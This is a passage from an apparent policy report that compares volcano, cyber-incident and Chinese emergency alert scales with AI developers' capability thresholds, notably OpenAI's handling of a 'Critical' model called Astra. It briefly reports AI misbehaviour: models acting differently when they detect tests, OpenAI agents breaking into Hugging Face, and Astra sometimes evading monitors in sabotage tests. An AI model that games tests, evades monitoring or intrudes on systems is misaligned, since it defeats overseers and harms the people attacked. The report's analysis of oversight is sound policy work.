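In October 2024 the Tokyo High Court rejected the finding of a breach as well. According to the Japanese Ministry of Justice's *国家賠償請求控訴事件*, the court held that keeping the level at 1 would be unlawful only if the decision was markedly unreasonable given what volcanologists knew at the time, the purpose of the law and the nature of the officials' work. Jiji Press' *御嶽山噴火、二審も遺族ら敗訴 気象庁の義務違反否定* (2024) reported that the signs of ground movement were too faint for officials to distinguish from noise. An appeal was before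 the Supreme Court in September 2025, according to Particle.news' *Otaki Marks 11 Years Since Mount Ontake Eruption With Memorial* (2025).

The High Court's test gives officials considerable room for judgement, even when they have criteria. There is good reason for this, as scientists who could be sued for every honest mistake might raise the level at the slightest tremor. But it also means the public can't assume that a trigger will automatically change the alert level. If a government published triggers for an AI alert, it would need to state whether officials had to follow them or only consider them.

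The Japan Meteorological Agency has since changed the label of level 1 from "normal" to a reminder that the volcano is active. In its July 2026 bulletin for Ontake (*火山活動解説資料*), the agency kept the level at 1 but warned of sudden bursts of ash and told climbers to bring helmets.

### Whakaari at level 2

Whakaari, also called White Island, is a volcano 48 kilometres off the coast of New Zealand. It erupted at 2.11 pm on 9 December 2019 with 47 tourists and guides on the island. Hot ash, gas and rock covered the crater floor in less than a minute. Twenty-two people died and the other 25 were injured, most of them seriously.

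The alert level was 2, one step above the volcano's usual state. New Zealand's scale runs from 0 to 5, and Thomas (2023) explains in *WorkSafe New Zealand v Whakaari Management Limited* that levels 3, 4 and 5 apply only once an eruption has begun. Level 2 was therefore the highest warning that visitors could have received before an eruption, but "2 out of 5" looks fairly low, and a tourist who saw it had little chance of knowing how the scale worked.

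The alert level also did not close the island. Moore (2025), in *Whakaari Management Ltd v WorkSafe New Zealand*, describes the level as a measure of current activity with no explicit forecast, although a rise implies that an eruption has become more likely. GNS Science, a government research institute, set the level. The tour companies' licences required them to obtain independent advice on volcanic activity and to cancel trips if the danger was unreasonable, but they lost money when they cancelled.

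An inquest in autumn 2026 heard how tour operators had interpreted the warnings. Six days before the eruption, a GNS bulletin mentioned "no direct hazard", which White Island Tours took as reassurance that tours could continue, according to Tourism Ticker. Tim Barrow, a director of another operator, admitted that his company had relied too much on the alert levels. Three survivors had told an earlier hearing that they did not understand the risks of going to the island. Explanatory text can therefore increase the danger if readers take a description of current activity as an assurance about the days ahead.

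The courts had to decide who should have acted. All five tour companies pleaded guilty to safety offences. The company that leased the island and licensed the tours went to trial. WorkSafe, the safety regulator, alleged among other things that this company should have reviewed the hazards whenever the alert level changed. A judge convicted the company in 2023. It appealed on the grounds that it ran no tours and had no such duty, and the High Court cleared it in February 2025. GNS Science was also convicted, but its *Whakaari update* explains that the conviction concerned its staff's helicopter trips, not the events of 9 December. A court dismissed a charge against the national emergency agency.

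So the companies with the most to lose from a cancelled trip bore criminal responsibility to the visitors. The inquest is still considering the regulators' part, and a former chair of White Island Tours told it that WorkSafe should have been prosecuted first. A court-appointed expert thought nobody should take tourists there, because steam-driven eruptions can come with little or no warning. If he is right, the useful rule would have been to keep visitors away at every alert level.

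A computer model might have given some warning. It uses small changes in ground vibrations to estimate the chance of an eruption within the next 48 hours. When researchers tested it on Whakaari data not used in training, it gave warning of four of five eruptions, with about 15 days of false warnings a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Earlier volcano warnings could mean more false alarms*. Five eruptions are far too few to establish its accuracy. Even so, closing the island for 15 extra days a year seems worthwhile for a good chance of preventing another 22 deaths.

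Volcanologists now know less about Whakaari than they did in 2019. After the charges, the island's leaseholder withdrew GNS's permission to visit, so it could no longer maintain its instruments there. By September 2026 gas emissions had been falling for months, but scientists kept the level at 2 because they had no monitoring on the island, according to 1XX's *Gas Emissions Continue to Decline at Whakaari* (2026). They raised it in October when the volcano emitted ash, and SunLive's *Alert level lowered as Whakaari eruption ends* (2026) reported on 3 November that they had lowered it again. An AI scale could also keep the level up when a developer refuses testers access to its model, so that the developer can't keep the level low by shutting them out.

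### Where the comparison with AI fails

Winson and colleagues could calculate a success rate because they had 194 eruptions with known dates. AI alerts have no such record. Geologists can also study a volcano's old deposits to learn how it has erupted before, but even a long record of AI alerts might be a poor guide to a new model that differs greatly from earlier ones.

Unlike a volcano, an AI model may also behave differently if it detects a test, so a reassuring result is less reliable than a quiet seismometer. An alert at Ontake could have moved the hikers but not changed the eruption, whereas an AI alert may change the danger itself. Attackers who read it may hurry to use the capability before hospitals patch their systems, or the hospitals may patch in time and prevent the attack.

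Volcanologists had one chance to interpret the tremors at Ontake before it erupted. AI testers have the advantage of being able to repeat an experiment. AISI, for example, could run the Zero Energy test again with human defenders or with the safeguards switched on.

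## The American cyber severity scale and China's four-grade emergency system

The United States and China both have official scales that cover some incidents caused by AI. The American scale grades a cyberattack by the harm it is likely to do, from white for a trivial event to black for a threat to the country's infrastructure or government. China grades emergencies of every kind, and its system includes a phase for warnings before anyone is hurt. Chinese planners added AI to this system in 2025, but much of the warning phase is still undefined.

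### Six levels, from white to black

In July 2016 President Obama issued a directive on how federal agencies should work together after a cyberattack. It came with a six-level scale called the Cyber Incident Severity Schema. The Associated Press's *Citing cyber 'revolution,' Obama issues attack response plan* (2016) compared the scale's colours to the terrorism alerts that the government had dropped five years earlier. *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines* (2023), from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), gives the criteria for the upper levels, and Cyber Policy Portal, an online database of national cyber policies, lists the levels' names and colours.

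| Level | Name and colour | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline (white) | Unconfirmed or trivial |
| 1 | Low (green) | Wider effects unlikely |
| 2 | Medium (yellow) | May affect interests such as public health, safety, national security or the economy |
| 3 | High (orange) | Likely to have a demonstrable effect on such interests, or on public confidence |
| 4 | Severe (red) | Likely to have a significant effect on public health or safety, national or economic security, foreign relations or civil liberties |
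| 5 | Emergency (black) | Imminent threat to wide-scale infrastructure services, the stability of the government or American lives |

The criteria combine the likelihood of harm with its severity. An incident that will probably embarrass a government department could reach orange because it would reduce public confidence. An incident with a small chance of killing thousands of people would stay at yellow on a literal reading, because it only "may" affect public safety. This is awkward for AI because a worrying test result usually points to severe harm of unknown probability.

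A "demonstrable" effect is also hard to distinguish from a "significant" one. CISSM's *Categorizing and Assessing the Severity of Disruptive Cyber Events* (2019), a policy brief from a University of Maryland research centre, called the directive an important step but objected that it gave no standard method for ranking incidents from 0 to 5.

CISA does have a scoring method for the incidents that organisations report to it. As Cyber Policy Portal explains, each category of information about an incident has a weight w, and each possible answer has a score s. The result is a weighted average between 0 and 100:

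Score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

The score then determines the colour. Suppose, as an invented example, that disruption so far counts for 50 per cent of the score, stolen data for 30 and potential harm for 20. A ransomware attack on a hospital that scores 80, 60 and 50 gets 68 overall. A dangerous capability that nobody has yet used scores 0, 0 and 100, and gets 20. A weighted average like this is a sensible way to prioritise break-ins, but it will nearly always put a danger that hasn't yet harmed anyone near the bottom.

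The method also accounts for whether incidents are connected. This could matter a lot for AI agents, which might break into hundreds of small organisations at once without doing serious damage to any of them.

### What an orange rating sets in motion

Level 3, coded orange, is the threshold for a significant cyber incident. The White House's *Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016) defines a significant incident as one likely to cause demonstrable harm to national security, foreign relations, the economy, public confidence, civil liberties or public health and safety, which is almost the same wording the scale uses for Level 3. The White House's *Annex for Presidential Policy Directive* adds any "major incident" on a federal agency's own network, as defined under a separate law.

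Federal agencies respond to a significant cyber incident through a Cyber Unified Coordination Group. Senior national security officials can order the group to form, or two agencies can request it. It forms automatically when the incident hits a company on the homeland security secretary's list of the most critical infrastructure. The group can also include state officials, foreign governments and private companies.

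Three parts of the government each lead a different task. The Justice Department, mainly through the FBI, investigates the attackers and tries to stop them. The Department of Homeland Security, in practice CISA, helps the victims repair their systems and looks for other organisations with the same weakness. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence collects and analyses intelligence about the threat.

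Much of this resembles the prepared orders behind a DEFCON level. Obama gave agencies 90 days to write procedures for an incident too big for their normal staff, covering leadership, personnel and premises, and 180 days to start exercises to rehearse them. Each agency also had to name a trained senior executive to represent it in the group. The group dissolves when the response no longer needs more than one agency or the special procedures, and a review of its work is due within 30 days. No American official has to keep renewing the group, whereas presidents have to keep renewing the Iran emergency.

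But these are all arrangements among officials. The directive gives agencies no new legal powers, so an orange rating would not have let anyone suspend Claude Fable 5 in June. It also doesn't tell a hospital or an AI developer what to do. *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the coordination group as an informal forum and points out that CISA, the national coordinator, has no clear authority to direct other agencies in a crisis. CSIS wants the government to plan a physical operations centre for the group, because an AI-enabled attack on several industries would probably disrupt the digital communications that officials use to coordinate.

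The six-colour scale therefore works almost like a yes-or-no decision. An incident rated yellow gets no coordination group, and one rated black gets the same kind of group as one rated orange, presumably with more senior members. *Who Is in Charge of Cyber Incidence Response in the Homeland*, an article published by the US Army War College, examined three cyberattacks and found that two fell short of "significant" despite their nationwide impact. It concluded that this greatly hampered coordination. Three cases are too few to show how often this happens, but the WHO committee had the same problem with a single threshold in January 2020.

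### The plan that stayed a draft

The directive also called for a national cyber incident response plan, which the government published later in 2016. In 2023 a new national strategy required CISA to update the plan. CISA (2023) expected to publish the finished version by the end of 2024.

In December 2024, CISA released its *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024), a draft marked on its front page as "pre-decisional" and not the government's final position. CISA took public comments until 14 February 2025. It does not appear to have issued a final version, and news reports in November 2026 still described the draft. The severity scale dates from 2016 and does not depend on the update. Because of the delay, however, the existing plan for a major cyberattack is ten years old and predates AI agents that can attack a network by themselves.

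### The "black" level in November 2026

The scale drew sudden attention in November after two weeks of problems with American computer systems. The aviation regulator grounded flights nationwide for more than four hours, and officials blamed network traffic that had overwhelmed old equipment. Microsoft's email service went down, and many JPMorgan Chase customers had trouble reaching their accounts. According to Common Dreams' *'We Demand Transparency and Investigations,' Says Ramirez* (2026), hackers had also planted malicious code on the websites of 178 organisations through a flaw in a shared testing tool.

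On 17 November the internal network of the National Security Agency (NSA) went offline, which the agency attributed to "temporary degradation during scheduled routine maintenance". Officials had no immediate evidence that it was an attack. Donald Trump had said "It's life" when asked about the disruptions on 16 November. On 17 November Delia Ramirez, a Democratic member of Congress, responded to what she called reports of coordinated cyberattacks and demanded an investigation.

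Newsweek reported that the United States had plans for a level 5, or "black", cyberattack. The Greek news site ot.gr relayed the story and described what such an attack might look like. In 2018 a federal advisory council warned that a prolonged power grid failure could disrupt water, telephones, transport, banking, fuel and health care. In 2022 CISA warned that the first two days of a major attack might bring confusion and loss of digital evidence, and that a long response could exhaust staff.

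The black level had existed for ten years, and the draft plan had been public for almost two. Nobody reported that the government had rated any of the November disruptions at black or any other level, and officials had found no evidence of a coordinated attack. Still, a reader who saw the headline in the same week as the outages could reasonably have concluded that the country was close to level 5. A scale that people hear about only after something has gone wrong will probably cause this confusion every time.

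Two former officials told Newsweek why such weeks might become common. Cynthia Kaiser, a former deputy head of the FBI's cyber division, thought the outages came partly from software updates that companies released too quickly and with too little testing. Theresa Payton, a former White House chief information officer, said organisations must either install security fixes at machine speed and risk breaking systems they depend on, or wait and leave themselves open to hackers who use AI.

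This is a problem for alert levels, because "patch within hours" is the obvious measure for a low AI alert. If Kaiser is right, patching that quickly may cost much more than the small sum in the hospital example earlier. An alert that made every hospital in the country install the same untested update on the same evening might cause the disruption it was meant to prevent. Officials could reduce the risk by asking a few hospitals to install it first.

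### No public level for an AI incident

The American government does not appear to have published a severity level for any incident that AI agents caused in 2026, including the July attack on Hugging Face. There is also no public record of a coordination group for any of these incidents.

This is weak evidence that officials never rated one. Under the directive, federal responders are to protect the details of an incident and generally let the victim decide whom to inform. A breached company might well prefer to keep the colour rating private. So the scale may have worked as intended for officials deciding how many people to send. But it has given the public no information about how the government ranks a break-in by AI agents against an ordinary ransomware attack, and a developer cannot learn from past ratings which conduct would reach orange.

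Officials have publicly warned about AI and hacking without using the scale. On 22 June the cyber agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand issued a joint alert (National Law Review, *Five Eyes Issue “Call to Action” to Protect Against AI Cyber Threats*, 2026). They told organisations to disconnect what did not need to be online, patch faster, replace unsupported systems, restrict access and rehearse for a breach. On 1 December CISA and foreign agencies published guidance on AI frameworks that carry out attacks. In *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks*, Otto (2026) noted that Switzerland, Italy and Germany had issued similar alerts, which described familiar attacks that now move faster and reach further.

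These warnings have an audience and a list of measures, and they came before most of the organisations they addressed had suffered any harm. But they have no grade, so a security manager with a limited budget cannot tell from the two documents whether the danger was greater in December than in June, or by how much.

### China's four phases

China's general emergency law, the Emergency Response Law, divides the work into four phases, which are prevention and preparation, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and rebuilding. China sorts emergencies that have happened into four grades of severity. It uses a separate four-colour scale, rising from blue through yellow and orange to red, to warn of natural disasters, accidents and disease outbreaks that officials expect. At orange or red, local governments can put rescue teams on standby and evacuate people before the event occurs.

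*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI entered this system. In February 2025, a new National Emergency Response Plan put "artificial intelligence security" incidents on a list of dangers that need mass monitoring and prevention, alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Two months later, Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership, that China should set up technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response for AI.

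The most detailed document is a guide to emergencies in generative AI services from TC260, a national standards committee. The committee released a draft in December 2024, the same month as the American draft plan, and issued the final version nine months later. The guide sorts incidents into ten categories, including AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with models, and grades them at four levels of severity. It recommends that companies automatically monitor their models' inputs and outputs, and sets out technical and administrative steps for each of the four phases.

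Zhang and colleagues take AI's listing alongside earthquakes as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophes, meaning events with at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage. A separate framework from TC260 gives this reading some support, since it discusses weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control over AI. However, that framework is not binding, and the listing does not specify what provincial officials should watch for.

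### What would trigger a Chinese AI warning

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that much of the technical work remains to be done. A weather forecaster can tie a yellow warning to an expected amount of rain. For AI, someone still has to decide which test results warrant a warning, who may issue it, and who must act on it.

Chinese regulators are in a better position than American ones to collect the evidence. Since August 2023, companies whose generative AI could influence public opinion have had to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. But these assessments mostly concern the models' output. Providers have to show, among other things, that a model upholds "core socialist values" and does not discriminate. A 2025 national standard lists 31 categories of risk, and most of the areas it covers are like these, including content, commercial fairness and individual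 rights. A model could meet all these requirements and still be very good at breaking into networks.

Chinese officials have shown some interest in more dangerous abilities. In November 2025 a government-affiliated research institute reported on fifteen Chinese models that write code and rated two of them high risk. One of its concerns was how often people without expertise could get a model to produce complete attack code. The report provided evidence of what the models could do, and if there had been a defined warning phase, the two high-risk ratings would have led to a known next step, such as a blue warning to companies that use the models.

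Zhang and colleagues propose to fill the gap with developers' safety policies, in which a company promises stronger safeguards once a model reaches a stated level of ability. Companies would write these policies in the prevention phase and test their models at set intervals in the monitoring phase. Zhang and colleagues want regulators to make both compulsory, and compare the approach to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. A voluntary framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI already has "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for unacceptable risk.

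The proposal fits the Chinese phases well, but Zhang and colleagues oversell it when they call the tests a real-time indicator of catastrophic risk. A developer would run its own tests and might have to delay a launch if a result crossed a line, so it would have a reason to hide bad results, whereas a state seismologist has no reason to hide an earthquake. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for hacking ability and self-replication without publishing the results. Unless developers have to send such results to a regulator, the danger could grow without triggering a warning phase that depends on them.

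China is not alone in this. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written by researchers in Beijing with contributions from Chinese companies and foreign experts, assessed the public arrangements of 24 countries. Fewer than 30 per cent had reasonably stable systems for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. Where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, the report recommends testing models before deployment, setting capability thresholds in advance and keeping the option of shutting a system down. But its definition of an AI incident requires consequences such as injury, disruption or loss of property, so a test result would not count as one.

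### A test result with no victim

An American official who had only the Zero Energy result to go on would first have to decide whether it was a cyber incident. The directive defines an incident as an event that actually or imminently endangers computers, networks or the information on them. The company in the test was fictional, so nothing was in danger.

However, the directive allows an incident to include an exploitable vulnerability in a computer system, its security procedures or its internal controls. If a model had found an unknown flaw in Windows during the test, the flaw could count. The jailbreak that Amazon's researchers reported in June might fit even better, because it was a weakness in the controls of a service in public use. But a general ability to break into networks is not a weakness in any particular system, so calling it a vulnerability would stretch the definition a long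 way.

If she stretched it anyway, the natural colour would be yellow, since the capability "may" affect public safety, and yellow triggers no further action. She could argue for orange. The coordination group would then meet, but the FBI would have no attacker to look for. CISA would do the useful work of finding organisations with weak networks and advising them, and the directive lets it do that at any level. The colour would add little beyond signalling that the government took the result seriously.

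Her counterpart in Beijing could file the result more easily, because it clearly belongs under monitoring and early warning, but he would not know which colour to assign it. The TC260 guide would help him only a little, because it grades incidents and is written for companies that provide AI services, while this advice would have to reach hospitals and banks.

The models belonged to OpenAI, and the testers worked for the British government. The proposal from Zhang and colleagues would require Chinese developers to test their own models, but none of them had built these. A Chinese hospital with an old records system is as exposed to an American model as to a Chinese one, so a warning phase that relied only on domestic developers' tests would miss the danger from foreign models. The official would need authority to issue a warning based on someone else's tests, much as a health ministry does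 when a new virus appears abroad.

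## Capability levels set by AI developers

Neither the US nor the Chinese government has decided which AI test results should raise an alert, but some AI developers have done so for their own models. They use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a company has promised stronger safeguards. In September 2026, OpenAI placed a model at the highest level of its scale based on test results, after holding back parts of the model's development for several weeks. OpenAI itself had defined the levels, run most of the tests and judged whether its safeguards were good enough.

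### High and Critical

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two capability levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas. A High capability significantly increases an existing danger, while a Critical one could create an unprecedented kind of danger.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | The model helps a novice create a known threat | It helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without a person |
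| Cybersecurity | It automates whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and use of flaws that matter to attackers | It finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without a person, or invents and carries out new attacks on hardened targets from a general instruction |
| AI self-improvement | It helps as much as a capable mid-career assistant for every OpenAI researcher would | It fully automates AI research, for example by making a generation's progress in a fifth of the time needed in 2024 |

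The levels concern only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The FRONTIER Act sets a lower casualty threshold for catastrophic risk, at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. OpenAI removed its "low" and "medium" levels in 2025 because they did not affect its decisions. Fineberg's committee gave WHO similar advice about phases that led to no separate response.

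A model at the High level needs security controls during development and, in biology and cybersecurity, safeguards against misuse before release. A model at the Critical level also needs safeguards during development. In 2025 OpenAI had not yet specified those safeguards, so it promised to "halt further development" of any Critical model until it had.

OpenAI starts with automated tests, and for each one it sets in advance a score that suggests the model may have reached a capability level. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, which can ask for deeper testing, such as attacks by human experts or tests by outsiders. The group recommends a level and safeguards, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision.

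The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, reports biology results against threshold scores that OpenAI based on the performance of human experts. Because Astra refused many questions, OpenAI also calculated what the model's score would be if every refusal were counted as correct.

| Test for the High level in biology | Threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
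| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Hands-on laboratory knowledge | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36% | 48% | 63% |

Astra passed three of the four thresholds on the more cautious count, and OpenAI treated it as High. The company suspected that two of the tests had become too easy to be very informative, and it thought laboratory studies might change its assessment. A threshold of this kind requires the company to examine a model closely but does not make the decision automatic.

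The thresholds for Critical in biology have a weaker basis. OpenAI introduced three new tests for Astra and admitted that choosing passing scores was difficult. It set preliminary scores after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra fell short on all three tests, and it scored 0.528 on an older test of virus design, below the threshold of 0.600.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI had reached that conclusion the night before. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet tighter security controls and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

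OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) reported that the company had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. If the new monitoring system detected a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the work unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the monitored work.

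OpenAI had another reason for these measures besides the capability evidence. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, in an incident that did not involve Astra, and the company later described the two-week pause as a response to that break-in. It is therefore hard to know how much OpenAI would have slowed down in response to a worrying test result alone.

OpenAI named Astra its first Critical model in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026. Some of the evidence was weaker than the scores suggest. Astra got full marks on a test of 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs web-page code in Chrome, but it may have seen some of those flaws in training. In one case, it could not exploit the flaw it had been given, so it recalled a different one and used that.

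Attacks on real software were more convincing. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, source code and standard tools, and supervised it without offering ideas. After 29 hours, it broke into a copy of a widely used browser that lacked some of the normal protections, and it took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user's account.

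Irregular, an outside testing company, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but did not succeed against any fully hardened target. OpenAI's definition refers to "many" hardened systems, so a stricter reading could have left Astra at High, but OpenAI chose the more cautious one. Astra's success in the Zero Energy test three months later somewhat supports that choice.

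OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September. The table compares its conduct with the rules it had published in April 2025.

| Framework | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Halt development at Critical until OpenAI has specified good enough safeguards | It paused Astra work that did not meet its new controls and continued the rest. It restarted the largest run on 28 August |
| Protect a Critical model during development | It isolated test environments, encrypted copies of the model and monitored its reasoning and actions |
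| Update the framework before any model reaches Critical (an expectation, not a promise) | It announced a revision on 18 August but does not appear to have published one before the release |
| Reduce the risk of severe harm sufficiently before release | The Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and leadership judged the safeguards sufficient |

Whether OpenAI followed the first rule depends on when the rule took effect. If it applied from 7 August, OpenAI should have stopped all work on Astra until it had settled the new standard. If it applied only from 1 September, OpenAI already had its controls in place and didn't need to stop work. The framework calls for extra safeguards when OpenAI expects a model to reach Critical, but it requires a halt only once the model reaches that level. A government scale would need a clearer rule for the weeks when testers can't rule out a higher level.

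The more serious weakness is that OpenAI worked out what a Critical model required while that model was waiting for release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) notes that most of the framework dated from 2023. OpenAI published a summary of its case for the safeguards and reasonably withheld details that could help attackers, but outsiders had no published standard to compare the summary with.

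The restrictions on Astra's release were a good example of a graduated measure. Ordinary customers got a version with strong limits on hacking, while a small group of testers got its advanced cyber abilities. Vetted defenders were to get access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. In OpenAI's tests, the ordinary version completed 2.4 per cent of requests to write code demonstrating a flaw, and the Daybreak Blue version completed 92 per cent. In June, Lutnick had to improvise a similar limit for Mythos 5.

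Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned these safeguards might block legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Monitoring is one of the main safeguards for Astra, OpenAI's first Critical model, but the company's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. When testers told it to evade the monitors during certain sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded. However, OpenAI found Astra less likely than the older model to break security rules of its own accord.

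### Promises under competition

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers known weapons and CB-2 covers novel ones, a division similar to the one between High and Critical in OpenAI's framework.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy that contains its thresholds and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. A reasonable argument for the change is that if one careful company stops while its rivals continue, a less careful company may soon have the most capable model, and the world may be no safer. The argument against it is that a promise to pause matters most when it is hard to keep, so the public can't rely much on a promise that a company can drop as competition grows.

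The two companies' later actions did not fully match their promises. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed down in August, while Anthropic maintained that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Yet by the end of November, Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. A company can therefore pause without having pledged to, but outsiders cannot predict when it will.

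OpenAI's framework also allows the company to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must rigorously confirm the facts, judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce it, and remain more protective than the rival. These conditions are better than letting it lower safeguards without notice, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them, and a second company with the same clause could then lower its own safeguards.

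A company can also weaken a scale by cutting the staff who apply it. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had dissolved its Preparedness team in July and moved senior members to other teams covering cyber and biological threats. Dent (2026), relaying the report in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, described the change as part of a wider restructuring.

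"We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," an OpenAI spokesperson said, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026). The spokesperson added that the research leaders for all three areas reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The denial and the report that the team was disbanded could both describe the same reorganisation, in which specialists moved into separate groups under one manager. That change would not have breached OpenAI's framework, which gives the main decisions to the Safety Advisory Group and the leadership. But the Financial Times also reported that several senior people, including the safety leader Johannes Heidecke, had recently left. A government that relied on OpenAI's levels would have wanted to know in July who was now doing the testing.

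### The proposals of 30 November

By November both companies were asking for rules that would also bind their rivals. According to *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed on 22 November that developers agree to common limits, which they would not cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a definite milestone. He thought AI might drive fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, and that monitoring could fall behind.

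Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea on 30 November in an essay called "People must remain in control of the future". The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports the essay's two principles. The first is that developers should limit how far superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people, exceeds human ability. They could raise the limit as safety techniques improve. The second is that developers should show they have sufficient safeguards before passing "successive capability thresholds", the first of which would concern whether people can still monitor the models.

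To measure capability, OpenAI favours perplexity, together with other tests. A language model reads text in small pieces called tokens and gives each possible next token a probability. If pᵢ is the probability that it gave to the token that actually came next at position i, then over a text of N tokens:

Perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N))

A lower perplexity means better prediction. If a model gives the right token a probability of 1/2 in one place and 1/8 in the next, its perplexity over the two is 4, the same as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time.

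Perplexity is attractive because it is a single number that improves fairly steadily as models get better. But Pachocki admitted that it is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't check OpenAI's figures, because they come from its internal code, as Diario TI reports. Another fault of perplexity as an alert trigger is that, like WHO's old pandemic phases, it does not measure harm. Two models with the same perplexity could differ greatly in their ability to break into a hospital's computer systems.

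The essay did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it. Altman and Brockman still gave one good reason for a common rule. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September and cited the competitive disadvantage. A company that pauses alone cannot tell whether its rivals are doing the same.

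Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had published his own proposal a few hours earlier, in the second part of an essay on pacing the most advanced AI. He argued that self-regulation was not enough and offered five principles for a law. Public agencies or licensed outside testers would examine models and could block their training or release. A developer would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successor.

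Under both proposals, developers would have to show better safeguards before crossing certain thresholds, and Amodei welcomed perplexity as a step towards a common measure. The proposals differ on who decides. Amodei's plan directly addresses the problem of developers grading themselves, but it needs legislation, and Congress had not passed even the narrower bills of July. OpenAI's could start sooner if the main companies agreed, though Anthropic's change of policy in February shows that companies can withdraw from voluntary promises.

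### Whether a government should adopt these levels

The best argument for adopting the companies' levels is that they have already worked to some extent. OpenAI responded to capability evidence within a day, four months before AISI published the Zero Energy result. Developers see the evidence first and have staff who know the tests. A government starting from scratch would probably spend years arguing over definitions that OpenAI has already tried on a real model.

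The obvious objection, which also applied to Zhang and colleagues' proposal for China, is that developers grade their own models even though a higher level costs them money. OpenAI accepted that cost with Astra, which counts in its favour. But it was under heavy scrutiny after the Hugging Face break-in, and one honest grade in that situation doesn't show what a company would do with a borderline result that nobody else knew about. A Critical label can also help to sell a model by showing customers how powerful it is.

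Penalties for breaking self-written rules make companies more likely to keep them, but also give companies a reason to write vaguer rules next time. Making the capability levels binding could therefore make them less precise. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports a watchdog group's allegation that OpenAI broke its own safety commitments when it released a coding model in February. OpenAI disputes the claim. A violation of the state's law could cost the company millions of dollars.

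The levels would be incomplete as a public alert even if every company graded honestly. They guide how a developer protects its model, but a hospital needs to know which of its systems to patch or disconnect. The threshold for severe harm is so high that a model could help criminals disrupt many hospitals without reaching it. OpenAI's scale also has no level above Critical, so it could not reflect the improvement when GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy much faster than GPT-6 Astra.

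A government could start from the companies' definitions but have someone else do the grading. AISI has the expertise to test cyber abilities, although every developer would have to give it access to models without their safeguards. Officials would then choose one set of tests and passing scores for every company, or write a common hazard scale. Without a common standard, an official told that one company's model was at Critical and another's was below CB-2 could not tell which was more dangerous, because the first label might concern hacking and the second concerns only weapons.

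## Proposals for a government scale of AI danger

Officials need a scale independent of both companies to compare OpenAI's Critical level with Anthropic's CB-2. Mark Kelly, a Democratic senator from Arizona, proposed one in a plan launched on 17 November 2026, according to Targeted News Service. His scale would grade AI models, but a national alert level also depends on who can obtain a model and how well its potential victims have protected themselves. Other American and British proposals from the same few weeks focus on the power to stop a dangerous model.

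### Kelly's hazard levels

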